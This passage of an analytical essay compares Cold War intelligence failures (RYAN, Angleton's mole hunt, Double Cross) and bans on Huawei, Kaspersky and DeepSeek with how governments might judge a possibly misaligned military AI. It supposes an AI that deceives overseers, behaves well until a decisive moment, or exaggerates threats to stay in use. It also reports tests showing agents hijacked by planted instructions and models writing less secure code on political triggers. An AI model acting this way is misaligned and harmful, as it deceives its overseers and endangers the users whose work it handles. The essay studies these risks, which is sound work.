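*Militarized Patriotism*, a 2007 reply, argues that neither presidential power nor public fear explains the failure, and describes an opposition that was already silent in early 2002, months before the campaign for war began. If fear is only a small part of the explanation, the Iraq case shows less about how an enemy affects people's judgement. Kaufmann himself thinks that everything on his list except the shock of the attacks is a lasting feature of American politics.

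### Operation RYAN

In 1981 Soviet intelligence services began watching for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, calls it the largest peacetime intelligence-gathering operation in history. According to a CIA study (1997), the KGB thought the balance of power was turning against the Soviet Union and making it more vulnerable. NATO was also preparing to put missiles in West Germany that could strike Soviet territory within minutes of launch.

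The memory of June 1941 probably mattered too. The Soviet government had ignored dozens of true warnings of the German invasion, so it had reason to fear missing another. Johnson and Tierney argue that states learn more from their failures than from their successes, and may learn too much from their failures.

Much of what is known about RYAN in practice comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Moscow sent its officers abroad a list of things to watch, such as how many lights were on at night in government buildings and whether hospitals were collecting more blood. It also asked about the price paid to blood donors, although British donors aren't paid. By Gordievsky's account, he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, and these reports alarmed Moscow into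 asking for more.

The officers could report signs of war without inventing anything. Lights really were on in the Ministry of Defence, though perhaps only for the cleaners. But a sign is useful only if it is more common before an attack than in an ordinary week, and nobody had ever observed the weeks before a nuclear attack. Moscow had asked for signs of war, so an officer who reported reasons to expect peace would have seemed to be neglecting his orders.

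The KGB also used a computer model, called VRYAN, to judge the danger. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that a special KGB unit ran the model, which was meant to measure Soviet strength objectively and warn when it had fallen dangerously low. The model drew on military, political and economic indicators, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Its designers assumed that the United States might be tempted to strike first if it gained a decisive advantage.

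Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* describes how the model expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The KGB considered 60% enough to deter an American attack and 70% a comfortable margin. Below 40%, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored sentence in the PFIAB report, the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. Business Insider calls this a "semi-automated green-light" for nuclear war, which overstates the computer's role, since political leaders would still have had to give the order.

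A more basic flaw was that the model measured Soviet weakness, but its users treated the score as a measure of how likely the Americans were to attack. A few years of poor economic growth could have lowered the score even if American plans had not changed. The score's precision may also have made this assumption harder to notice.

No evidence has emerged that the United States was planning a surprise attack in those years. Soviet leaders may have had accurate information about this. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing for war. RYAN still continued for years.

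### How alarmed Moscow was by Able Archer

In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO staff held an exercise called Able Archer, in which they practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Some historians think the Soviet leadership feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and consider the episode the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis.

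There is substantial evidence that the Soviets were alarmed. The PFIAB report found that they had put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert during the exercise. Gordievsky reported that Moscow sent urgent messages to its stations abroad. In June, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times that miscalculation could lead the two countries into nuclear war, and Harriman thought his worry was real. The 1997 CIA study also concluded that genuine fear explained the wider war scare better than propaganda did.

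Sceptics reply that little of this shows the Soviet leadership expected an attack that November. American intelligence agencies judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles has argued that the Soviets knew a good deal about the exercise and that RYAN was still far from fully working in 1983. A leader can also warn about miscalculation without believing that the other side has decided to attack. Andropov, moreover, had an interest in making Americans worry about their new missiles.

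New documents have not settled whether Soviet leaders nearly started a war over Able Archer. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* reports that most of the newly available East German and KGB files on RYAN do not deal with the exercise. But the files mainly cover 1984 onwards, after the exercise, so its absence from most of them is only weak evidence that it caused little alarm. The evidence that Soviet leaders feared the United States in the early 1980s is much better than the evidence that they came close to war over Able Archer.

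### When the warning concerns one's own side

Rivalry seems to have made leaders quicker to believe warnings about the enemy. American senators, Bush's officials and the KGB all accepted weak evidence of danger, and they had little patience with anyone who thought the estimates were wrong. Still, they did not dismiss every objection. The CIA lowered its missile figures in 1959, before it had any satellite photographs, and American intelligence corrected the remaining error within two years. The later correction required photographs and a well-placed spy, whereas a successful missile test and the launch of Sputnik had been enough to raise the alarm.

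It is harder to show that rivalry made officials resist correction. People defend their estimates in peacetime too, and none of these cases has a peacetime equivalent to compare it with. Fear of the enemy may have led officials to believe the first warning, and ordinary pride and self-interest may then have kept them from accepting corrections.

A warning that a government's own AI is misaligned resembles a warning that the government's estimate of the enemy is wrong. In both cases, someone claims that a source or tool the government trusts is faulty, and acting on the claim means doing less against the enemy. Johnson and Tierney argue that people are too fearful when they judge others and too confident when they judge themselves, and that both biases grow stronger as war approaches. Their theory implies that a general who counts the AI among his own forces will be overconfident about it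 just when he is most suspicious of the enemy. He may also keep using it longer if he adopted it himself, since Johnson and Tierney find that people responsible for a failing policy are more likely to persist with it.

The general might still see the AI as an outsider. People are especially sensitive to dangers that somebody causes deliberately. In one experiment, participants found electric shocks more painful when another person gave them on purpose. If the general came to see the AI as an agent with its own aims, or suspected that the enemy had tampered with it, he might accept much weaker evidence against it. An engineer who reported only some odd log entries would give him less reason to accept weaker evidence.

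Overestimating the enemy's strength can also lead a government to keep a suspect AI. Under the signal-detection rule, a leader who wrongly believes that the enemy's AI is about to overtake his will demand too much evidence before giving up his own, even if his reasoning is otherwise sound. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites AI researcher Missy Cummings's warning that countries can easily fake advances in AI and draw others into costly attempts to match them. An enemy could therefore make a government keep a dangerous system just by boasting, as Khrushchev did about his missiles.

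The danger would be greater if a government used the suspect AI itself to estimate an enemy's strength, as the KGB used VRYAN. A misaligned AI whose goal was to stay in use could exaggerate the threat, and its users would be inclined to believe it. An analyst who noticed would have to persuade them that the enemy was weaker than they feared and that their own system was misleading them.

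## Mole hunts: intelligence services that distrusted good sources

Intelligence services often depend on people they have reason to doubt. A defector may know more about the enemy's service than anyone on his new side, but the enemy may have sent him to mislead them. If the discounting thesis is right, a service in a dangerous contest will keep using a useful defector and play down any warning about him. The CIA did the opposite in the 1960s when it imprisoned one of its best sources for more than three years.

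### Golitsyn and Nosenko

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff, which protected the agency from enemy spies, from 1954 to 1974. He had learnt the work in wartime London, where the British were deceiving Germany with spies they had caught and turned. In *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, Royden (2011) thinks this experience shaped his ideas for the rest of his career. His friendship with Kim Philby almost certainly shaped them too. Philby was a British intelligence officer who had secretly worked for the Soviet Union since the 1930s and fled to Moscow in 1963.

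In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected in Helsinki. He knew of one Soviet agent in the CIA, a man called Sasha who had worked for the agency in Germany, and at first he said there were none in senior posts. A year later he was telling the CIA's director that the KGB had staged the Soviet Union's quarrel with China and even the Cuban missile crisis. He may have got the idea about China from one of his American questioners, who had wondered aloud whether the quarrel was a trick. By October 1964 he was saying that the CIA might contain 30 moles, or enemy agents working inside it.

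Another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 because he needed to replace money he had lost. His information identified a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty, and the CIA officers who met him cabled headquarters that he had proved he was genuine. One of them, Tennent Bagley, later denied ever believing this. By the end of the month, Bagley had read Golitsyn's reports and was building a case that Nosenko was a plant, a false volunteer under KGB control.

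Nosenko defected in early 1964, about ten weeks after Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy. Oswald had lived in the Soviet Union, and Nosenko said he had handled Oswald's case himself and knew the KGB had never recruited him. The Soviet government would have wanted Americans to hear this, so the CIA had good reason to be careful.

But the CIA's officers had already made up their minds about Nosenko. They locked him up in April, and somebody told the examiner for his first lie-detector test that Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break him. From August 1965 he spent about two years in almost complete isolation. Richard Helms, who became the CIA's director in 1966, eventually let the agency's security office start again with a new interrogator. In 1968 both that office and the FBI concluded that Nosenko was genuine. He had lied about his rank and some smaller matters,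 but other apparent lies were due to poor translation.

Meanwhile Angleton was looking for the moles Golitsyn had warned of. In November 1964 the CIA and FBI began a joint search called HONETOL. The CIA gave Golitsyn its officers' personnel files so that he could pick out suspects. Within months the FBI decided that Golitsyn was unreliable and withdrew, but Angleton carried on. According to Royden, the only real spy among the suspects was Igor Orlov, the man called Sasha, who had stopped working for the CIA in 1961.

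### How the suspicion sealed itself

Angleton started from a true premise, that a service can't deceive an enemy for long without knowing whether he believes the lies. The British knew because they were reading German radio messages. Angleton argued that the KGB must have a similar source, which could only be moles in the CIA. He reasoned that these moles would tell the KGB about any genuine Soviet volunteer, so a volunteer who had not been arrested had to be under KGB control. A defector who vouched for Nosenko therefore had to be a plant too. Because Golitsyn was the only KGB defector who reported the plot, Angleton concluded that he was the only one telling the truth.

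A 1976 internal CIA study by John Hart, a former operations officer, describes how this affected the CIA's reading of ordinary evidence. Nosenko had suggested that the CIA try to recruit two of his friends, Soviet diplomats who drank heavily and enjoyed life abroad. Other sources independently suggested that one of them, Vladimir Suslov, might be open to an approach. Such agreement would normally make a tip more credible, but in a memorandum of 7 July 1964, the CIA's Soviet division wrote that it supported "our suspicion that he is being offered to us". Hart concluded that the theory had "shattered the whole basis for confirmation", because every source might be part of the same deception.

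Some of this distrust was legitimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a defector is a plant. If other sources usually confirm 80 per cent of what genuine defectors report and 40 per cent of what plants report, one confirmed report lowers that chance to a third. But if the KGB feeds its plants true information and controls the other sources, they may confirm 80 per cent of a plant's reports as well. Confirmation is then equally likely whether or not the defector is a plant, so the analyst should stay at 50 per cent.

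The mistake was to count confirmation as a sign of guilt without counting its absence as a sign of innocence. If other sources confirm 90 per cent of what plants report and 80 per cent of what genuine sources report, a confirmed report raises the chance that a source is a plant from 50 to 53 per cent, and an unconfirmed one lowers it to a third. Yet in March 1964 CIA officers had argued that Nosenko supplied so little useful intelligence that it cast doubt on him, while his friends were suspected because what he said about them checked out.

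A better test was to ask how much the KGB would give up to make a plant credible. It might sacrifice an old agent or two, but Nosenko gave information on about 2,000 KGB officers and 300 of their agents or contacts. He also described a system of hidden microphones that the Americans then found in their Moscow embassy. Leonard McCoy, a reports officer in the Soviet division, argued in 1965 that information like this showed Nosenko was genuine. Angleton's supporters could still answer that the KGB was protecting moles worth even more. By that reasoning, further disclosures would only imply a bigger secret, so no amount of information could clear him.

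The way the CIA worked made the error harder to correct. Hart found that the agency had no written criteria for deciding whether a Soviet defector was genuine. Angleton preferred to explain his ideas in conversation and never set out the whole theory in a documented report, so nobody could examine it. Murphy, who headed the Soviet division, rejected McCoy's paper, and McCoy eventually went over his head to Helms. The security office moved Nosenko out of his cell without telling the division or Angleton's staff.

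### What the mole hunt cost

Golitsyn had recalled that Sasha's surname began with K and ended in "ski". This fitted Peter Karlow, a CIA officer born Klibanski. The FBI cleared him in 1963, but the CIA still pressed him to resign. Richard Kovich's career stalled even though there was no evidence against him. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and the family of Kovich. Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders* reports that about 40 officers came under suspicion and 14 were seriously investigated, some only because they had Russian origins or a name beginning with K. Murphy came under suspicion too, although he had believed in the plot. *Of Moles and Molehunters* (Cram, 1993) recounts that Clare Petty, who worked for Angleton, eventually decided that Angleton was either a fraud or a KGB agent.

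Some sources suffered more than the officers did. Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer living under cover in South Africa, had given the CIA valuable intelligence for more than six years. Angleton decided he was a plant, and the South African authorities learnt that he was a KGB spy. In 1969 they handed him to West Germany, which wanted him for a spy swap with the East. A CIA review ten years later found he had been honest.

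The suspicion also spread to allies. CF2R's *In his defector he trusted*, by the French historian Gérald Arboit, describes how the Norwegians jailed Ingeborg Lygren, a secretary in their intelligence service, after Angleton began to suspect her. They soon released her for lack of evidence, but the real Soviet spy, Gunvor Haavik, remained free until 1977.

The sources the CIA never gained are harder to count. Nearly all its best Soviet agents before 1970 were volunteers, so a theory that treated volunteers as plants undermined its main way of getting good Soviet sources. Hart said nobody knows how many more it might have had.

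Adolf Tolkachev's case gives some idea of what the CIA lost by distrusting good sources. Tolkachev, an engineer who designed airborne radar, approached the agency's Moscow station chief at a petrol station in January 1977 and asked to talk. The CIA ignored him, and he kept coming back, according to the journalist David Hoffman, who writes that fear of KGB deception hampered the agency for many years. Tolkachev became a CIA spy only in 1979. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) treats him as one of the outstanding agents of the Cold War.

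Angleton had left the CIA two years before Tolkachev first approached it, so he was not the one who turned Tolkachev away. His caution may have persisted there, but the agency also had newer reasons to be cautious, because the KGB broke up two CIA operations in Moscow later in 1977.

### The case for Angleton

Angleton had good evidence that the Soviets could run deceptions on this scale. In the 1920s their secret police had controlled the Trust, a supposed underground movement that Western services supported. Between 1948 and 1952 the Americans and British helped a Polish resistance group called WiN, which Poland's communist security service was secretly running. Then, around 1960, a series of betrayals in Western services came to light. Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the CIA had moles too. But Golitsyn was the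 only source he had to guide the search.

Robarge, a CIA historian, also doubts the familiar story that Angleton shut down operations against the Soviet Union for years. The case of Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, supports his doubt. Angleton always insisted that Polyakov was a plant, but the CIA went on running him into the late 1970s and came to regard him as one of its most productive sources. Helms and a colleague likewise refused to give up on Penkovsky, the colonel who had called the missile gap a hoax, when Angleton turned against him. So even at the height of the mole hunt, the CIA's leaders sometimes kept a valuable source whom their own expert had denounced. This is what the discounting thesis predicts, though in these cases the leaders were right because the warnings were false.

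Helms admitted to Time that Angleton had fallen in love with Golitsyn, but he credited Angleton with keeping moles out of the CIA. That claim is doubtful, since Cram lists two moles who were in the agency in Angleton's time, one working for Czech intelligence and one for the Chinese. Robarge concludes that Angleton was a useful voice of caution until the early 1960s and did more harm than good afterwards.

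Bagley never accepted that Nosenko was genuine. He argued that the KGB had sent him in 1962 to hide moles who had been working in American intelligence since the 1950s, and he drew up 20 questions that he said Nosenko's defenders could not answer. At a 2012 conference (proceedings in Hoffman and Ostermann's *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*, 2014), he complained that calling Angleton paranoid made real Soviet deceptions look like fantasies. But some of his evidence comes from former KGB officers whom he did not name. The Washington Times (2023) reports that KGB files copied by another defector describe Nosenko's defection as a serious setback. The KGB had little apparent reason to falsify its own files, so Nosenko was very probably genuine.

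The historical record has gaps. Hart's team had about six months, hardly looked at the FBI's part in the affair, and wrote when opinion in the CIA had turned sharply against Angleton. Cram spent six years on a 12-volume history of Angleton's staff. The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018) reports that the CIA had still not published it.

Much worse moles came later. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985 and was not caught until 1994. He and Robert Hanssen of the FBI betrayed Polyakov, whom the Soviets executed. Some critics blame the CIA for weakening its counterintelligence after Angleton left. Ames started more than ten years later, so the connection is uncertain, but it is plausible that officers who remembered the mole hunt were slow to accept that this time there was a mole. If a government wrongly scrapped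 a sound AI, its officials might likewise be slower to believe the next warning.

### Moscow and the Cambridge spies

The Soviet Union made Angleton's mistake before he did, during a war for its survival. Soviet intelligence had recruited Philby and four other Britons after they studied at Cambridge in the 1930s. During the Second World War they sent Moscow thousands of secret documents. In *The Sword and the Shield* (1999), which draws on the copied KGB files, the historian Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin say that Moscow decided in 1943 that all five were working for the British.

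Moscow's analysts found the material too plentiful and too good. They wondered how young men with a communist past had got into such sensitive jobs. They were also sure that Britain was running major spying operations inside the Soviet Union, though Philby and Anthony Blunt truthfully reported no such operations. Moscow sent a team to London to follow the Cambridge Five and catch them meeting their British controllers, but its members spoke no English and found nothing.

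By the summer of 1944 other sources had confirmed some of Philby's reports, and Moscow changed its mind about him. It could do so because its analysts still counted confirmation in a source's favour. They had also kept collecting the documents. A service can think a source is treacherous and keep using him, as a government might with an AI.

### Sources who deserved suspicion

While Moscow doubted its honest spies, Germany made the opposite mistake and believed agents whom the British controlled. The British had caught virtually every German agent in their country and were using many of them to send false reports, in an operation called Double Cross. Its leading agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who invented a network of more than 20 sub-agents. Three days after the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, he told the Germans that the landing was a diversion and that the main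 attack would come near Calais. The Germans awarded him the Iron Cross and kept strong forces near Calais for weeks, though historians debate how much his message influenced that decision.

J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that ran the double agents, later wrote that it was almost impossible to discredit an agent whom the Germans had come to trust. The British once tried by having an agent make crude mistakes. They wanted the Germans to realise that he was under British control and to conclude that the other agents, who made no such mistakes, were genuine. The Germans went on trusting him.

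German counterintelligence was playing the same trick on the British in the Netherlands. In March 1942 it captured Huub Lauwers, a radio operator for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's sabotage organisation, and made him keep transmitting. Lauwers left out the security check meant to show he was free. SOE staff in London noticed but kept sending agents. The Germans caught more than fifty and killed most of them. In memoirs written half a century later, with the benefit of hindsight, Leo Marks, who was in charge of SOE's codes, said the Dutch messages had worried him because they never contained the coding errors that frightened people make.

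Two of the captured agents escaped in August 1943 and eventually reached Britain. By then the Germans had used one of the captured radios to tell London that the pair had changed sides, and the British locked them up. SOE came to suspect truthful agents because it trusted a false source, as Stalin had with Starshina.

### What decided the direction

All these services faced a dangerous enemy. During the same war, two trusted false sources and a third suspected honest ones, so danger alone cannot explain which mistake a service made.

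Career interests explain some of these misjudgments. Garbo's German controller in Madrid owed his standing in Berlin to Garbo's reports, and SOE's Dutch section needed a network to show for its work, so neither had much to gain from finding out the truth. Angleton's career, however, rested on suspicion. He was the CIA's authority on Soviet deception, and by 1969 he was arguing that clearing Nosenko would mean repudiating Golitsyn. Bagley fits this explanation less well, because he had discovered Nosenko and might have expected a triumph if Nosenko was genuine.

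Independent checks mattered more. The British could read German messages and see whether their lies had worked. The Germans had few aircraft that could get over England to look, and when they compared two agents' reports, the same British committee had usually approved both. But a check is useful only if people agree beforehand to act on what it finds. SOE ignored a check designed for this situation, and the CIA explained away plenty of confirmation.

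The kind of deception people expected probably determined what they did with a check. Angleton expected a vast plot, and Moscow's analysts expected British treachery. SOE's Dutch section seems to have expected tired agents who forgot their procedures. Knowing that a trick existed was not enough, since Britain and Germany each used captured radios against the other and each was fooled by the same trick. Secrecy may be part of the reason, because very few British officers knew about Double Cross, and those running agents in the Netherlands may never have learnt how easily a captured radio could fool its owners.

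### A suspect AI and a prized defector

A useful AI suspected of deceit resembles Nosenko in that its good work can look like bait. A minister who believes that a misaligned AI would behave perfectly until the decisive moment may take a perfect record as a bad sign. If he also takes every error as a bad sign, no behaviour could clear the AI. To avoid Angleton's mistake, testers should write down before each test which result would make them trust the system more. If they can't think of one, the test can't help them decide whether to trust it.

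A government could just as easily repeat the Germans' mistake by relying on one copy of an AI to check another copy's work. If the two agreed, the government would have little more reason to trust the work than the Germans had to trust one British-controlled agent because another confirmed his reports.

Bagley suggested a third way of handling a suspect source. In November 1964 he and a colleague told Helms that even if the KGB was offering them one of Nosenko's diplomat friends, they could take what it was willing to give up and "sort the good from the bad". Helms replied that the CIA had already spent months doing this with Nosenko. A government could likewise use the work of an AI it distrusts but check each piece. With a fast targeting AI, it could probably check only a sample and would have to accept the risk in the rest.

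An AI is in some ways easier to investigate than a defector like Nosenko, who could defect only once. Engineers can put the same AI through thousands of slightly different situations, including some in which it appears to have a chance to betray them. They can also examine the program itself, although they cannot yet reliably determine its aims that way.

In another respect, judging an AI's loyalty is harder than judging a defector's. A service that sends a false defector has to give up real secrets to make him credible, which is why Nosenko's information was such good evidence that he was genuine. An AI with hidden aims gives up nothing by choosing targets well, so its usefulness is much weaker evidence of loyalty. There would also be no enemy archive to settle the argument afterwards, because nobody sent the AI.

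The CIA could also do without Nosenko, whose imprisonment lost it information but not a campaign. SOE's Dutch section could not easily have replaced its network, and it trusted its radios for far too long. A wartime commander would depend on his targeting AI at least as heavily as SOE did on its network. The AI would also lack the foreign connection that first drew suspicion to Nosenko and to the CIA officers with Russian names.

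## Suspicion of foreign-linked technology

Governments also suspect technology because of where it comes from, much as the CIA suspected officers with Russian names. Over the past decade, rival states have restricted each other's network equipment, software, chips and AI models, usually without publishing proof that the product had done harm. So a government with a rival can act against a product on weak evidence. In nearly every case, though, a foreign company had made the product, and the government could manage without it.

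### Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese company, is the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. A company that supplies a mobile network might be able to copy its traffic or shut it down, and Western governments became more worried about this after China passed its National Intelligence Law in 2017. Under Article 7, Chinese organisations and citizens must support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei denied that the law could force it to install backdoors (hidden ways into its equipment). It said it would refuse, but critics doubted that any Chinese company could.

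In August 2018 Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks without naming a flaw in the equipment. The government objected to any supplier likely to take orders from a foreign state that conflict with Australian law. The same month, the US Congress restricted federal purchases of Huawei equipment.

Under a 2010 agreement, Huawei set up an evaluation centre where its own employees helped the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, examine its products (Fortune, 2019). In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects, but DW quotes the board's warning that "a range of actors" could exploit them, which might have included criminals as well as Chinese spies. The next report described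 a vulnerability "of national significance". Huawei fixed it before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

The centre found no backdoor, but that was only modest evidence that none existed. A deliberate backdoor can look like a careless mistake, and Huawei's code contained many such mistakes. In 2019 the centre also could not generally confirm that British networks were running the code it had inspected.

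Even so, in January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In July it reversed this and ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G by the end of 2027. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it used, and British officials said they could no longer vouch for products built with unfamiliar replacements. American pressure probably mattered too. But the official reason suggests that Britain would tolerate known defects in equipment it could inspect, and became much stricter when it expected to lose the ability to inspect it.

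The British government estimated that its restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The US Congress provided $1.9 billion to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, mostly in small rural networks, and allowed about $3 billion more in December 2024. Acting on suspicion was expensive for both countries, but they had years to replace the equipment, more time than a wartime commander might have, and they kept using it in the meantime.

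### Kaspersky

An antivirus program has to read the files on a computer and may send suspicious ones to its maker. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal agencies to remove products made by the Russian company Kaspersky, partly because Russian law could compel the company to help Russia's security services. Newspapers then reported that Israeli spies had watched Russian hackers use Kaspersky's software to search for American secrets. Kaspersky said that its program had collected secret American files from a home computer while looking for malware, and that the company had deleted them.

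In 2018 a US appeals court upheld Congress's ban on Kaspersky software as prevention rather than punishment, so the government did not have to prove that Kaspersky had helped Russia. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of the software to anyone in the United States. There was more evidence of harm than in Huawei's case, though much of it stayed secret. Kaspersky's software was also much easier to remove, because other companies sold good antivirus programs.

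### Government bans on DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its AI model R1 on 20 January 2025. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks began blocking access to DeepSeek eight days later, and that the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices. At least 17 American states have some form of government ban on DeepSeek, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

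Eight days is long enough to read DeepSeek's privacy policy, in which the company said it sent users' requests and files to servers in China, but too short to find out what an AI might do in unusual circumstances. The first bans therefore had a sensible basis, but it had little to do with how the model behaved.

DHS extended these bans to all civilian federal agencies in an order dated 24 July 2026, issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It made the order public only in October. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) describes the first order under that act, which excluded the Swiss software company Acronis.

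In explaining its DeepSeek order, DHS said that the company's servers are in China, where the law gives the state wide access to private companies' systems, and that the company collects personal data when people open accounts. DHS also feared that government staff would type sensitive information into their prompts. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of these privacy concerns could apply to American models too. DHS also warned about the models' behaviour, saying they could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content (MeriTalk, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*), though any language model can do that.

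The order also covers products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers without sending prompts to China. DHS's remaining worry about such products was that the models might contain malware or other security flaws. But according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the research DHS cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software.

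By November 2026 the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence had issued their own orders against DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that neither order details its reasons. Contractors who discover they have supplied a DeepSeek product to a civilian agency, or used one on its contract, must report it within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

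According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), a civilian agency could ask to keep DeepSeek if removing it would harm an essential function, but it had to say how it would reduce the risk. The rule is reasonable, but it also lets an agency's need for the technology outweigh suspicion of it, as the discounting thesis would predict.

### How DeepSeek's models performed in tests

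The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, published the main American government evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, eight months after the first bans. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were private, so developers could not easily have trained their models on those questions.

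NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent, for example by planting instructions in material it reads while working for someone else. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick to get round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

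These are good reasons not to give DeepSeek access to an office's email, wherever its servers are. But CAISI was measuring how easily an outsider could misuse the models. A misaligned AI might do very well on such a test, since one pursuing its own aims would have reason to ignore a stranger's instructions. The government also had a stake in the result. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates.

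Chinese models have since changed a good deal. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models, but cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none succeeded, although the model gave way sooner than closed American models to attacks designed specifically for it. A model's Chinese origin is therefore a poor guide to how easily somebody could hijack it. The assessment had no section on backdoors or hidden aims, the dangers that would most worry someone who suspected the maker.

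### Whether DeepSeek writes worse code for China's critics

One set of experiments came closer to looking for disloyal behaviour. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of whom the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. It tried 121 variations and repeated every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI judged how secure the code was, and it agreed with a human expert on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers.

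CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive phrase, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Among 121 prompt variations, a few will look bad by chance, so the Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than the finding that references to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly worse. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program.

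CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. It suggested instead that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line had taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that the model then behaved badly in general when those names came up. If so, the model was misaligned in roughly the sense used here, because its developers did not intend the result.

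In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz and a colleague tried several approaches but could not reproduce CrowdStrike's finding. They cautioned that CrowdStrike had left out details of its method and that they had no background in security. In one of their experiments, about 85 per cent of R1's code counted as vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for the share to rise.

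A 2026 study by the consultancy Booz Allen gives CrowdStrike some support. It tested four Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models, but not the American one, wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the American government. The increases were 130, 20 and 5 per cent. None of the models wrote a backdoor. The flaws passed an ordinary code review and showed up only in security testing.

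Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* has weaknesses, however. The models refused so many tasks that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, all on tasks that the models had agreed to do. Booz Allen also says that the Chinese models refused every request that might harm Chinese interests, but its own chart shows no model refusing more than 80 per cent of the time. The company works largely for the American government, which is another reason to want an independent replication. It is plausible that some Chinese models write worse code for some users, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

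### Chinese restrictions on American technology

China treats American products in much the same way. In May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron. The regulator said a review had found serious security problems, but it did not describe them. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation, because the United States had sharply restricted sales of advanced chips to China seven months earlier. Chinese buyers could get similar chips from South Korea.

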